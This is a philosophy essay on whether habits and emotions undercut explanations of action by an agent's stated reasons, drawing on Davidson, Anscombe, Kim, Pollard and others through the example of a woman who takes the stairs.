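# Habits, emotions and the explanation of actions by the agent's stated reasons

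## What it means to explain an action by the agent's reasons

In the philosophy of action, a reason explanation explains what someone did by citing the considerations for which she did it. People routinely give such explanations, saying that he left early to catch his train or that she sold the car because it cost too much to run. Habits and emotions also help cause what people do, often without being mentioned, which raises a doubt about how much the reasons explain.

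A woman works on the fourth floor of an office building and takes the stairs every morning. When a colleague asks why, she sincerely says that she does it for the exercise. After years of this, she turns towards the stairwell without thinking. She is also afraid of lifts. An honest answer to why she takes the stairs could mention the exercise, the years of repetition or the fear. She gives only the exercise as her reason, and it is not obvious how much her statement establishes about why she acts as she does.

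### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

Most contemporary philosophers distinguish the reasons there are for doing something from the reasons for which a person does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the term "normative reason" for a reason that counts in favour of an action and so helps to justify it. If climbing four flights of stairs a day is good for the heart, that is a normative reason for the woman to climb them, and equally for her colleagues who take the lift. The reason need not be decisive, since a bad knee would count against the climb. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour the action, and in the light of which she acts. She can be wrong that it favours the action. Even if climbing stairs did nothing for anyone's health, the exercise could still be what motivates her.

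Explanatory reasons are a wider class, because they include things that help to explain an action although the agent never counted them in its favour. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, but her supposed infidelity motivates it. His jealousy also helps to explain it and gives a good hint of what his reason was, but he does not treat his jealousy as a point in favour of killing her.

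The woman's fear of lifts may work as Othello's jealousy does, leading her to take the stairs without having any particular objection to the lift. But it may also give her a consideration, such as that the lift could stick between floors, and then she climbs the stairs to avoid getting stuck. That consideration would be an ordinary motivating reason, and her fear would explain why it weighs so much with her. Her habit is less likely to give her such a reason, because people do not often cite the fact that they always do something as a reason for doing it.

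The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that there is a single notion of a reason, which people use to answer different questions, and he warns against treating these distinctions as dividing reasons into kinds. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, in which case the same fact both favours the tax and motivates the government. Or it may tax them because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If those members still cite obesity to voters, their stated reason (the reason an agent gives) differs from their operative reason (the reason for which the agent in fact acted).

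Such ministers are lying, but a stated reason can differ from the operative one even when the speaker is not lying. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that people usually know their reasons without evidence or observation, though on rare occasions evidence may show them to be wrong. How rare those occasions are is an empirical question. The woman's stated reason is "for the exercise". Whether it is also her operative reason depends on what it takes for a reason to move someone.

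### The instrumentalist account

A widely held answer builds a reason out of an end and a belief about the means. On the instrumentalist account, a person does A for a reason when:

1. she wants some end, E;
2. she believes that doing A serves E;
3. this want and this belief together make doing A reasonable in her eyes;
4. the want and the belief cause her to do A;
5. they cause it in the right way.

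The woman wants to keep fit and believes that climbing the stairs will help. The climb makes sense to her because of this desire and belief, and if her explanation is correct, they are also why she climbs.

The pattern comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", where he called the pair of attitudes a "primary reason". Speaks (2009) states it more generally in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*: the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions with some property, believes that her action has that property, and acts because of these two attitudes, in the right way. The property might be that the action serves an end, or that it is what she promised to do. Someone who keeps a promise simply because she made it may have no further aim, so the instrumentalist account fits her only if keeping her word can itself be an end. The account needs a broad reading of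 "wants", and even then it covers only actions done for a reason. Rosalind Hursthouse has argued that some intentional actions, done in the grip of an emotion, do not depend on any such belief.

*Action and Rationalization* (Asarnow 2021) gives a case that shows why the requirement of reasonableness is needed even when the causal requirement is met. Someone walks to the library to borrow a book, and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. There is only one walk, and both wants helped to cause it, yet avoiding ice is not this person's reason for going to the library. The two reasons are distinct only because each want makes sense of the walk under just one of its descriptions, as going to the library or as keeping to the sunny side. Similarly, the woman's climb also wears down the stair carpet. Her wish for exercise caused that too, but she does not wear down the carpet for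 the sake of exercise.

This requirement should be weak, though. Asarnow wants to allow for highly irrational actions, such as a thirsty person trying to put a coin into a pencil sharpener, and he rejects the thesis that an agent must believe her action is good. It is enough that something about the action appeals to her, given what she wants and believes.

Two other uses of "instrumentalism" could cause confusion. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, uses it for the doctrine that people can choose their means more or less rationally, but that their ends are neither rational nor irrational. One can accept the five conditions and reject this doctrine, since the conditions concern what moves people and leave open whether some ends are foolish. In the philosophy of mind, the word can also mean the view that beliefs and desires are useful devices for predicting behaviour rather than real mental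 states. The account of reason explanation requires these states to be real, because a state that does not exist cannot move anyone to act. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, mentions Jerry Fodor's argument that they are real: we can predict people's actions by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and this success would be hard to understand if the ascriptions described nothing.

A more closely related thesis is that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Candace Vogler regards this as the default view in contemporary philosophy. It shares the picture of reasons in the first two conditions, but does not by itself imply that reasons are causes.

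Philosophers dispute whether the woman's reason is a state of her mind. When she considers what to do, she thinks about stairs and her health, not about her own beliefs. Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are facts, such as the benefits of climbing. If the reasons people act for were mental states, he argues, nobody could act for a good one. The dispute is partly verbal. Stephen Darwall has pointed out that Dancy uses "motivating reason" for the consideration in the light of which someone acts, while Michael Smith uses it for the desire and belief that explain the behaviour. The instrumentalist account is compatible with both uses. The woman acts on the consideration that the climb is exercise, and the explanation cites her desire for exercise and her belief that the climb provides it.

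Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, goes further and denies that reasons of any kind are mental states. She also distinguishes the claim that explanations by the agent's reasons are causal explanations from the claim that the reasons are mental items which cause the action. The two are easily confused, but some philosophers hold only the first, which is weaker. The weaker claim is enough to raise a problem about habit and fear, because if "she climbs because it is exercise" is a causal explanation in any sense, the other causes of the climb may bear on whether that explanation is true.

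### Davidson's argument from "because"

When Davidson published his paper, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* traces this consensus to Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wittgenstein's followers. Alvarez notes that the consensus was exceptional, because the received view since at least Descartes had been that a voluntary action is a bodily movement caused by an act of will, which is a mental event.

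Davidson argues for returning to causes because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Capraru gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons for travelling to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. She would like to see both and knows that the trip would allow it, so her wants and beliefs alone cannot settle which reason she acted on. Davidson proposes that her reason for going is the one that caused her to go.

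The staircase example allows the same comparison between two versions of the woman. In both, she wants exercise, believes that the stairs provide it and finds the climb sensible for that reason. In the first version, this moves her to climb. In the second, she climbs entirely out of fear, although she would give her colleague the same sincere answer. "She climbs for the exercise" is true only in the first version, even though her desire, her belief and the reasonableness of the climb are the same in both. A causal difference is the obvious candidate for what "because" adds.

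As Speaks observes, this argument rests on the lack of an alternative, so its strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. Capraru thinks opponents have by now supplied some. Carl Ginet holds that, at least for free actions, the intention accompanying the action determines the agent's reason, whether or not that intention causes anything. For example, Amelie travels in order to see Carol if she intends, in travelling, to see Carol. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal instead to the purpose at which an action is directed, and they do not think causes can explain this directedness.

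Ginet's proposal seems to me to fit Amelie better than it fits the woman on the stairs. 

A woman who climbs the stairs only out of fear could still intend, as she climbs, to get some exercise. On Ginet's test, she would then be climbing for the exercise, even if the intention made no difference to anything she did. A defender of Ginet can accept that result, but only by giving up the contrast between the two versions of the woman.

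Capraru gives a different argument for the causal view. People very often do what they have reason to do. This is unsurprising if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but it looks like a huge coincidence if reasons have no causal power over actions. In its simplest form, this argument supports only the general claim that reasons cause actions. A further argument is needed for the stronger claim at issue in the stairs example, that causation is what makes one reason rather than another the operative one.

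The timing of the climb is also puzzling, because the woman has wanted to keep fit for years, yet the climb happens at ten to nine on a Tuesday. Alvarez describes a common reply, that lasting states are background conditions that produce an effect together with a triggering event. The woman's wish to keep fit would then be a standing cause of the climb, and her arrival in the lobby would be the triggering cause. Her habit and her fear are also lasting conditions, and her arrival may trigger them too.

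### Causing an action in the right way

The conditions in Davidson's 1963 paper were only necessary, as Speaks stresses, and Davidson later gave an example that shows why causation is not enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They give him a reason to let go and they cause him to let go, but he never chose to do it and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a wayward or deviant causal chain.

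According to Brewer, this is the wrong kind of dependence. The climber's grip loosens because of his belief and desire, but the fact that they are reasons for letting go plays no causal part, so any sufficiently horrible thought might have had the same effect.

Speaks sketches a repair that treats simple and complex actions differently. When an agent does something directly, such as moving a hand, the want and the belief must keep guiding the movement while it lasts, whereas nothing guides the climber's fingers as they slip. When an agent does one thing by doing another, the result must come about according to the agent's plan. Suppose the woman gets fit, but only because a colleague who sees her on the stairs signs her up for a running club. Her want helped cause her to get fit, but in a way she never thought of, so she can hardly claim to have made herself fit by climbing the stairs.

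Guidance is hard to define, however. Harry Frankfurt, whose objection Speaks discusses, describes a driver whose car coasts downhill at a speed and in a direction that suit him. Frankfurt counts the car as under the driver's guidance, even if he never touches the controls, because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong. If Frankfurt is right, guidance can consist in what an agent would do rather than in anything she is doing. This matters when someone climbs the stairs out of habit, because her wish for exercise may not affect what she does between one floor and the next. Capraru expects that there are several right kinds of causal chain, some typical of deliberate action and some of action that is rational but habitual and unreflective, though he leaves it to others to describe them.

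Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil argues that this despair contains a valuable insight, and *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that a general criterion is unnecessary. For now the condition excludes the climber but gives no general test for other cases, so a reader might suspect that an action done from habit or fear is already wayward. The climber's case lends that suspicion little support, because he does not let go on purpose, whereas the woman does climb the stairs on purpose.

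### The view that reasons are not causes

The main rival to the causal account descends from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of action, traces it to her notion of practical knowledge, the special way an agent knows what she is doing when she acts intentionally. Anscombe identifies intentional actions by asking a series of "Why?" questions. A man moving his arm up and down might answer that he is operating a pump, then that he is sending water up to a house, and then that the water will poison the people in it and so bring about a change of regime. Each answer places the same movement in a wider setting, and the questions end when he gives something that, in his eyes, makes the whole worth doing.

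Michael Thompson, one of her successors, points to explanations that mention no mental state. Someone asked "Why are you chopping the nuts?" might answer "I'm making a salad." Thompson thinks that answering "because I want to make a salad" would only indicate that the salad is at an early stage. The woman on the stairs could likewise explain her climb by telling her colleague that she is getting her exercise, which is the larger action the climb is part of.

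According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*, Anscombe denied that explanations by an agent's reasons are causal partly because they answer a different question. A man asked what produced his yell may mention an irritation or the sight of a dog, but he is unlikely to mention an intention. Other opponents of the causal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts, argued that causal explanation depends on laws, while a reason explanation shows how the action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. Others argued that giving a reason merely redescribes the action, and that a cause must be distinct from its effect.

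The argument from redescription is the weakest of these. As Speaks puts Davidson's reply, one can describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused, but the drilling and the pain are still two things. The argument from laws requires more than ordinary causal explanations provide, since anyone can know that a stone broke a window without knowing a law about which blows break which windows. Anscombe's own point is harder to dismiss, because people do hear "what produced it?" and "what was it for?" as different questions. But it doesn't solve Davidson's problem. The woman who acts only out of fear can also describe herself as getting her exercise, and an account of the point of an action still has to explain why that description gives her reason in one version of the case and not in the other. Causalism has since become the dominant view, and according to *Reasons, actions,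 and the will*, philosophers now often regard it as an obvious truth, though the replies of Ginet, Wilson and Sehon suggest that it is less obvious.

If Anscombe is right, the habit and the fear help explain what produced the climb, the exercise explains its point, and both explanations can be true. If the causal account is right, the wish for exercise, the habit and the fear are all possible causes of the same event, and one can suspect that the habit or the fear caused the climb even though the woman credits her reason. None of the five conditions mentions habit or fear. She could apparently satisfy all five on a morning when she went to the stairwell out of years of habit and hurried through the door at the thought of the lift. Should the account include a further condition, an exclusion clause, so that she would not count as climbing for the exercise in such a case?

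## Whether a reason explanation must exclude other causes

A colleague who learns that the woman has taken the stairs for years without thinking, or that lifts frighten her, may conclude that exercise is not really why she climbs. The argument below reconstructs what the colleague might be thinking, and its wording does not come from any particular philosopher.

1. A reason explains an action only if it is why the agent acted.
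2. If a habit or an emotion produced the action, then the habit or emotion is why she acted.
3. An action has only one "why".
4. Therefore, if a habit or an emotion produced the action, the reason does not explain it.

If the argument's premises are true, the instrumentalist account needs a sixth condition, an exclusion clause. A strict clause would require that no habit, emotion or similar cause contributed to the action. A limited clause would bar only bypassing causes, which would have produced the same action whatever the agent's reasons had been. If the argument fails, the account may not need either clause.

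The strict clause would rule out nearly all reason explanations, since most people drive to work and ring their parents partly out of habit or feeling, even though they also do these things for reasons. The result is odder for Humeans, who, according to Michael Smith's *The explanatory role of being rational*, hold that an action is a bodily movement caused in a suitable way by a desire and a belief, and that movements with other causes merely happen to people. If the habit's contribution meant that the woman's desire and belief no longer counted as the cause of her climb, the climb would be something that happened to her, like a sneeze. This result is unwelcome, but it does not show which premise is false.

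The phrase "why the agent acted" can mean the whole explanation of her action or only part of it, and neither meaning makes both premise 1 and premise 3 plausible. If it means part of the explanation, premise 1 is plausible, since a reason that played no part in her acting cannot explain what she did. But premise 3 is then implausible, because a crash or a climb has many partial explanations. If it means the whole explanation, premise 3 is plausible but premise 1 is not, because hardly any cause is the whole explanation of anything. Ice on the road, for example, can explain a crash even though the driver was also going too fast.

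Premise 2 has a similar weakness in the word "produced". If the habit merely added to the woman's inclination to climb, it is part of why she climbed, and her reason could be another part. The habit is more plausibly the whole explanation if it would have taken her up the stairs on its own.

It is unclear what a whole explanation would be. In *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, Bridges (2023) imagines a woman who says she drove downtown to get a haircut. Asked why she didn't take the train, she says the new timetable made it too inconvenient. She then attributes the timetable to the mayor's budget, and the mayor to the history of the city's machine politics. The questioner may want to know any of these things. Bridges concludes that an explanation is complete or incomplete only in relation to a particular gap in someone's understanding. If he is right, premise 3 has no definite meaning until someone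 specifies the gap.

### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

The best-known defence of something like premise 3 comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who was writing about physiology rather than habit. *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (2010) discusses a person climbing a ladder. One can try to explain the climb by physiological processes and laws, or by the climber's goals and beliefs. Norman Malcolm argued in 1968 that the climb cannot have both explanations. Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, argues that it can, but he also defends the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. It follows that when an action has two explanations, at least one is incomplete or depends on the other.

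In *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, Moore (2016) sets out the reasoning behind the principle. If a physiological event was enough for the climb, the climb would have happened whether or not the climber had his belief and desire, so the belief and desire seem irrelevant. Kim also appeals to simplicity, since a second complete explanation would be unnecessary.

Kim's principle supports premise 3 only within narrow limits. Lee McIntyre notes that Kim himself saw that "complete" and "independent" are ambiguous. Agustín Vicente states the principle with an exception for overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough for the same effect. The principle also allows two incomplete explanations to be true together, and on any natural reading of "complete", neither the woman's habit nor her reason completely explains her climb. She might take the lift despite her habit if she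 had a heavy suitcase, and her wish for exercise might not be enough to get her up the stairs on a tired morning.

Moore defends a stronger principle, that a complete explanation excludes even explanations that depend on it. For example, the traditional psychological explanation of sleep is tiredness, but Moore thinks we can drop that explanation if a physical one in terms of neural connections is complete. He models this on a change in Kim's view of causes. Kim once allowed that a pain could cause fear because the pain depends on a brain state that leads to the fear, but he later dismissed this as an "empty verbal ploy". Moore lists several critics who had found even the original principle too strong.

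Even if Moore is right, a complete account of what happened in the woman's nerves and muscles would threaten the explanations by habit and fear in the same way as the explanation by her reason, because all three are psychological. Moore thinks that mental explanations are safe if mental states do not reduce to physical ones, but that would protect all three. Either way, the principle does not support the inference that she climbs out of habit and *therefore* not for the exercise.

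### Causes with different roles

People who ask for "the" cause of the climb may also be comparing different kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The explanation is that someone earlier wired the thermostat to the heater, an event the philosopher Fred Dretske calls the structuring cause. The wiring itself, which lasts from the installation to the cold evening, is a standing cause.

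The hundreds of earlier climbs that built the woman's habit are structuring causes. We can cite both her arrival in the lobby and her habit, just as we can cite both the cold evening and the wiring. But her habit and her wish for exercise are both standing causes, so this distinction does not show that they have different roles.

In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the distinction to argue that facts about what a person's inner states represent can be structuring causes of behaviour, while biological events trigger it. On this view, what a belief represents would help to explain why a brain state came to control a movement, and neuroscience would explain why the movement happened now. Ludwig objects that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his behaviour by his reasons, although he would have no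 history of learning. He also argues that in Dretske's theory an inner state acquires its content by coming to control a movement, so the content comes too late to explain why the state controls it.

Another of Ludwig's objections counts against the strict clause. The belief that someone has insulted you leads to no fixed behaviour. A timid person may do nothing, while an impetuous one may return the insult or plot revenge. The result depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, and on habits, attitudes and dispositions. Ludwig raises this against Dretske, who ties a belief to a particular movement. But if it is true of beliefs in general, reasons never produce behaviour on their own, and a clause that excluded every contribution from habit or temperament would exclude conditions on which the effects of reasons depend.

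The exclusion argument depends on how the other cause is related to the reason. Nerve signals carry the woman's decision to her legs, and long practice in climbing stairs saves her from planning each step. These are implementing causes, and they do not compete with her reason because it takes effect through them. Her fear might be a contributing cause, which adds to her inclination to climb alongside her wish for exercise. Or it might be a bypassing cause, so strong that she would have climbed whatever she thought about exercise. The role of her fear could change from one morning to the next.

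The limited clause targets the right cases, but it probably adds nothing. If the woman climbs only out of fear, the fourth condition of the instrumentalist account already rules out exercise as her reason. Now suppose that this morning she also thinks about her health and decides to climb, and that either the fear or the decision would have been enough on its own. The fear is still a bypassing cause by definition, since she would have climbed whatever her reasons had been. So the limited clause implies that she does not climb for the exercise, which seems wrong. Her climb is overdetermined, which shows at most that her reason was not necessary for it.

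A defender of the clause could redefine bypassing causes as those that produce the action without the reason contributing, but then the clause merely repeats the fourth condition. It would still be useful as a warning, because if someone would have done the same thing whatever her reasons had been, we have grounds to suspect that the reason she gives did not contribute to her action.

### How much of the climb is due to the reason

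Someone might accept that the reason and the habit both contribute and still want to know which contributes more. The invented figures in this table give the chance that the woman takes the stairs on a given morning, if we leave her fear aside.

| | With the habit | Without the habit |
|---|---|---|
| With the reason | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Without the reason | 0.50 | 0.05 |

She now has both the reason and the habit. Removing only the reason lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.50, a loss of 0.45. Removing only the habit lowers it to 0.60, a loss of 0.35. Removing both lowers it to 0.05, a loss of 0.90. The two separate losses add up to 0.80, so 0.10 of the joint effect can't be attributed to either cause alone.

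The figures change if we start with a woman who has neither the reason nor the habit. Giving her only the reason raises the chance by 0.55, and giving her only the habit raises it by 0.45. These gains total 1.00, which is more than the joint effect of 0.90. The reason's share of the joint effect is therefore half on the first calculation and about 61 per cent on the second. Averaging the two calculations gives 0.50 for the reason and 0.40 for the habit, which add up to 0.90. But averaging is a convention that no fact about the woman shows to be correct.

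So there is no unique answer to how much was due to the reason, even for someone who knows every number in the table. But the reason did make a difference, because she is more likely to climb with it than without it, whether or not she has the habit. The same holds for the habit. By contrast, if a fear bypassed the reason and kept the chance of climbing at 0.95 with or without it, the reason would make no difference.

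These chances over many mornings, however, do not settle what happened on one of them. On a particular Tuesday the woman may climb purely from habit, even though her wish for exercise makes a large difference over the year. One test for the single case is to ask what would have happened without the reason. Capraru points out that without her reason to meet Carol, Amelie would not travel to Chicago, although she would still have her reason to meet Steve. The test works for Amelie because she would not have gone for Steve alone. It is less reliable for the woman, because habit would take her up the stairs on half of all mornings even without her wish for exercise.

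### Explaining why she did one thing rather than another

A reason and a habit can also explain different things about the same action. Suppose the building has two equally steep staircases and the woman always uses the one on the left. Her wish for exercise explains why she climbs the stairs rather than taking the lift. Her habit explains why she uses the left staircase, which her wish for exercise cannot explain because the other staircase would exercise her just as well. Philosophers call an explanation contrastive when it explains why one thing happened rather than a specified alternative, and these two contrastive explanations do not conflict.

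The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that most choices resemble the choice between the staircases. He held that an agent's reasons normally support several options, and none more strongly than the others. He inferred that an agent's view of her reasons can only partly explain what she does. The rest of the explanation has to come from her will, perhaps through an attachment to one option that reason allows but does not require. A habit could plausibly play the same role.

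Bridges agrees with Raz that reasons leave options open but denies that this creates a gap. He thinks that giving a reason means giving an end that the action serves, and most ends can be achieved in more than one way. He once baked a cake to thank a neighbour for his kindness. A bottle of wine would have done as well, but his wish to thank the neighbour still explains why he baked the cake, and he doesn't have to show that a cake was the better present. It was enough that the cake suited his purpose and that, as far as he could see, baking it wouldn't interfere with anything else he cared about.

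Bridges and Raz both allow that the wish to thank a neighbour explains the cake, but they disagree about whether it could explain it *completely*. Raz's view is a particular problem for the strict clause, because it implies that something besides the agent's view of her reasons helps explain even the typical intentional action. Smith, in *Beyond Belief and Desire*, describes a shopper who faces three identical boxes of cereal and just picks one. Smith cites a 1995 study by Christenfeld in which people choosing among identical items tended to avoid the ends of the row. No one would deny on the basis of this tendency that the shopper took the box because he wanted cereal.

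Contrasts do not remove every conflict between explanations. In the invented figures, the reason and the habit both affect whether the woman takes the stairs rather than the lift, so both help explain the same contrast. An agent can also give a reason that doesn't answer the question. If the colleague asks why she always uses the left-hand staircase and she replies that she does it for the exercise, she has explained why she climbs the stairs but not why she chooses that staircase.

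The hardest contrasts are between one reason and another. Amelie says that she is going to Chicago because of Carol and not because of Steve. She may be sincere and remember correctly what she thought about when she decided, but that may not be what moved her. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates flowers of any kind. Some philosophers think that Ashwin's beliefs determine which of these considerations he acted on, while others think it depends on which of them must be true for his action to succeed in the normal way. Butterfill points out that the two sides could agree about every case and still disagree about what makes the answer true.

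Ashwin has no easy way to find out on either view. Butterfill also discusses people who run for the last bus and miss it by a wide margin. They may have been trying to reach it before it left, or hoping that the driver would see them and wait, but quite possibly they were aware only of dismay at the thought of missing it.

This uncertainty undermines the woman's explanation less than it undermines Amelie's. "For the exercise" means that exercise moved her, not that nothing else did. Evidence that habit also moved her would refute only the stronger claim that exercise alone did. If she is terrified of lifts, her answer may still mislead her colleague, who will probably assume that she has mentioned everything important, but it can be true. Davidson's argument from "because" does need the stronger kind of claim, since it depends on the possibility that one reason moves a person while another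 reason they have does not. It does not require that anyone can tell when this has happened.

### The disposition to act on reasons

A want and a belief will not lead someone to climb the stairs unless she is disposed to put them together. Carl Hempel included such a disposition in his account of action before Davidson's paper appeared. In his schema, which *Explaining the Explainers* quotes, we explain why someone did a certain thing by showing that he was in a certain type of situation, that he was a rational agent, and that any rational agent would do that thing in that type of situation. His rationality is a standing condition that helps to explain why his reasons lead to action, rather than one of those reasons.

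*Explaining the Explainers* questions whether the schema fits an action such as Thomas Becket's change of lifestyle when he became archbishop. People can revise or reject the policies they have tried to follow, and sometimes do improbable things, so it is hard to find a rule about what *any* rational agent would have done in Becket's place.

Smith keeps Hempel's disposition but does not rely on such a rule. He imagines John, who wants to get muscly more than anything else and is certain that exercise would do it. Davidson accepted a principle which implies that John will exercise if he does anything intentionally. Smith replies that if John is bad at connecting ends with means, he may never form the desire to exercise. Even if John has the capacity to connect them, he also has to use it on the occasion. So Smith counts using this capacity as a third cause of every action, alongside desire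 and belief.

People can have this capacity to a greater or lesser degree. In a variation on the example, John believes that he can get muscly by exercising a lot, or sooner by exercising less and taking pills, and he chooses the pills. He may be fully rational about means and have picked one of two acceptable options, in which case he would have exercised if there had been no pills. Or he may tend not to form desires that would take a long time to satisfy, in which case he might have done nothing. Either way, he exercises and takes the pills to get muscly, but his temperament affects what he would have done without them.

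A strict clause that barred every lasting disposition would therefore bar rationality, which the instrumentalist account needs. A defender of the clause might reply that rationality responds to what the agent wants and believes, whereas a habit or a fear does not. But this reply gives up the strict clause, because it bars only dispositions that operate regardless of the agent's reasons. The defender also assumes, without argument, that habits and fears always operate that way.

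Could a person replace such dispositions with a further reason for each step? Christine Korsgaard holds that a reason guides someone only if she recognises it as a reason and this recognition motivates her. McAninch discusses the objection, which he finds in Peter Railton and in Arpaly and Schroeder, that this requirement leads to an endless regress. Suppose the woman recognises the exercise as a reason to climb. If she also needs guidance to get from that recognition to the climb, she has to recognise the recognition itself as a reason, and the same problem arises again each time, so she would never start climbing.

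Korsgaard tries to stop the regress by appealing to principles that are part of what it is to act, but McAninch argues that this fails. A simpler way to stop it is to accept that at some point people just respond to a reason, without a further reason for responding. The regress undermines the idea that a reason must produce an action without help from other causes, though it does not show that reason explanations are compatible with the influence of habits or fears in particular.

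### If reasons are not causes

If reason explanations are not causal, as Anscombe held, the exclusion argument fails sooner, because "why" refers to the point of the action in premise 1 and to what produced it in premise 2. Ludwig, who does think that reasons are causes, says that explanations of action both explain why the behaviour occurred and show what there was to be said for it from the agent's point of view. A habit could fully explain what caused the woman to climb the stairs without showing what she thought there was to be said for climbing them.

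Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, proposes an account of reason explanation that does not require it to be causal. An agent acts for certain reasons when, for those reasons, she settles the question of whether to act, thereby forms an intention, and carries it out. Habit might make the woman quicker to settle the question, and fear might make the lift look worse to her, without either replacing her reasons. But the problem of bypassing returns if she turns towards the stairwell before any question about the stairs comes up, because it is then unclear whether she settled it this morning, years ago or never. Hieronymi deliberately leaves unanalysed what settling a question involves, so her account does not determine which.

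Opponents of the causal view also have to consider what the agent would have done without her reason. George Wilson, whom Capraru quotes, regards it as a fundamental fact about agency that people will not try to do something unless they see an objective it might serve. This is easy to accept when a person has thought about what she is doing, but less obvious when she has climbed the same stairs every morning for years and might well climb them without any objective.

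## How habits and reasons can explain the same action

Whether the woman's habit competes with her reason for taking the stairs depends on what a habit is and on what citing one explains.

### What a habit is

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) defines habitual action by three features. The agent has done the same thing repeatedly, she does it automatically, without deliberating or trying, and she remains in control of it and so is responsible for it. The woman has climbed the stairs on hundreds of mornings. She does not deliberate about climbing them today, but she would stop if she saw that someone had just mopped the steps.

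A habit is also tied to a particular setting. According to Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, someone who habitually takes the bus home does not therefore have a habit of taking the train, and only the second habit could explain why he is boarding a train now. The setting can include the agent's aims. For example, a driver may always take a certain road when she is going home.

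These features separate habits from several things that resemble them. The kick when a doctor taps someone's knee is a reflex, which the patient cannot hold back. A British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais is acting from habit, and Pollard points out that this does not free him from blame. A dentist who washes his hands between patients has a habit, whereas someone who keeps washing his hands although he badly wants to stop has a compulsion. A skill is an ability that need not incline anyone to use it, so a pianist can play scales without being in the habit of playing them. Character traits are usually broader than habits. A generous person may lend money, share the credit for her work and help a friend move, even if she has never done any of these things before, while a habit of leaving large tips shows only in restaurants.

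A habit also differs from a policy, though less obviously. Owens (2017) explains in *Habitual agency* that someone can adopt a policy of running every lunchtime before she has run once, for reasons that favour the whole pattern. A habit requires her to have acted before, perhaps for a different reason each time. She might walk on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday to take her mind off work and on Wednesday to get away from a family row, and have a habit of walking by Friday.

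Automaticity is the most disputed of the three features. Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, imagines Clyde, a boss who habitually fires someone when he is angry. One day he is furious, thinks for a moment about whom to fire, and picks Alex, whom he dislikes most. His habit explains why he fired Alex rather than leaving him alone, and his deliberation explains why he fired Alex rather than anyone else. Since Clyde did only one thing, Hornett concludes that a single action can come from both habit and deliberation. A critic could say that Clyde's habit is *deciding* to fire someone. Hornett answers that this would be a different habit, because a person could regularly decide to fire people and never go through with it.

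Hornett's answer seems right, but Clyde's habit and his deliberation explain different contrasts, just as the woman's reason for climbing and her habit of using the left-hand staircase do. The example therefore doesn't settle the case where an agent hasn't deliberated at all and both her habit and her reason seem to explain why she took the stairs rather than the lift.

### Whether a habit is a cause

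Pollard thinks that philosophers of action have overlooked how much habits explain. People tend to mention a habit only when it is odd or leads to a mistake, as with nail-biting or a missed turning. But *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) notes that habits also help people get up, dress, eat breakfast and travel to work, and could explain a vast number of actions that nobody asks about because they go well. In his thesis, Pollard argues that many such actions are rational although the agent does not do them for reasons. He blames Davidson's influence for the assumption that rational action and acting for reasons go together, and thinks it comes from treating deliberate action as the model for all rational action.

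In later work, Pollard argues that some of the states philosophers cite as reasons are habits, and that these are not causes. The favourable attitudes Davidson uses to explain actions are a mixed group, and we can ascribe some of them to a person only because of what she has done over the years. Pollard argues that a state that extends over years cannot cause something that happens at ten to nine on a Tuesday. Today's climb is one of the events that make up the habit, and citing the habit explains the climb by placing it in that pattern. Similarly, we can explain why a pianist plays a B flat by saying that it is part of the tune, although the tune does not cause its notes.

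If habits are not causes, the woman's habit cannot be a rival cause to her reason, and the exclusion argument fails for habits. But suppose two women have climbed the same stairs for ten years, and last week one of them had a stroke that destroyed her tendency to turn towards the stairwell. Both climb today, the stroke patient only because the lift is broken. Both climbs continue the same pattern, yet only one of the women climbs out of habit. The difference seems to lie in their present state, most obviously in whether they still have the disposition that the earlier climbs produced. Pollard could deny that the stroke patient's climb belongs to the pattern, but he would then have to say why, and the natural answer is that the disposition did not produce it. So even if a history of climbing does not cause today's climb, the disposition that results from it can.

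Maria Alvarez makes a more modest claim, that a habit can be a reason *why* someone acted without being a reason *for which* she acted. Hornett applies this distinction to Clyde, whose habit helps to explain the firing although he does not count it in favour of firing anyone. In this respect a habit is like Othello's jealousy. The woman can therefore climb the stairs both out of habit, as her colleague says, and for the exercise, as she says, because these are different kinds of reason. But the distinction does not show that she has any operative reason on a morning when she turns to the stairs without thinking.

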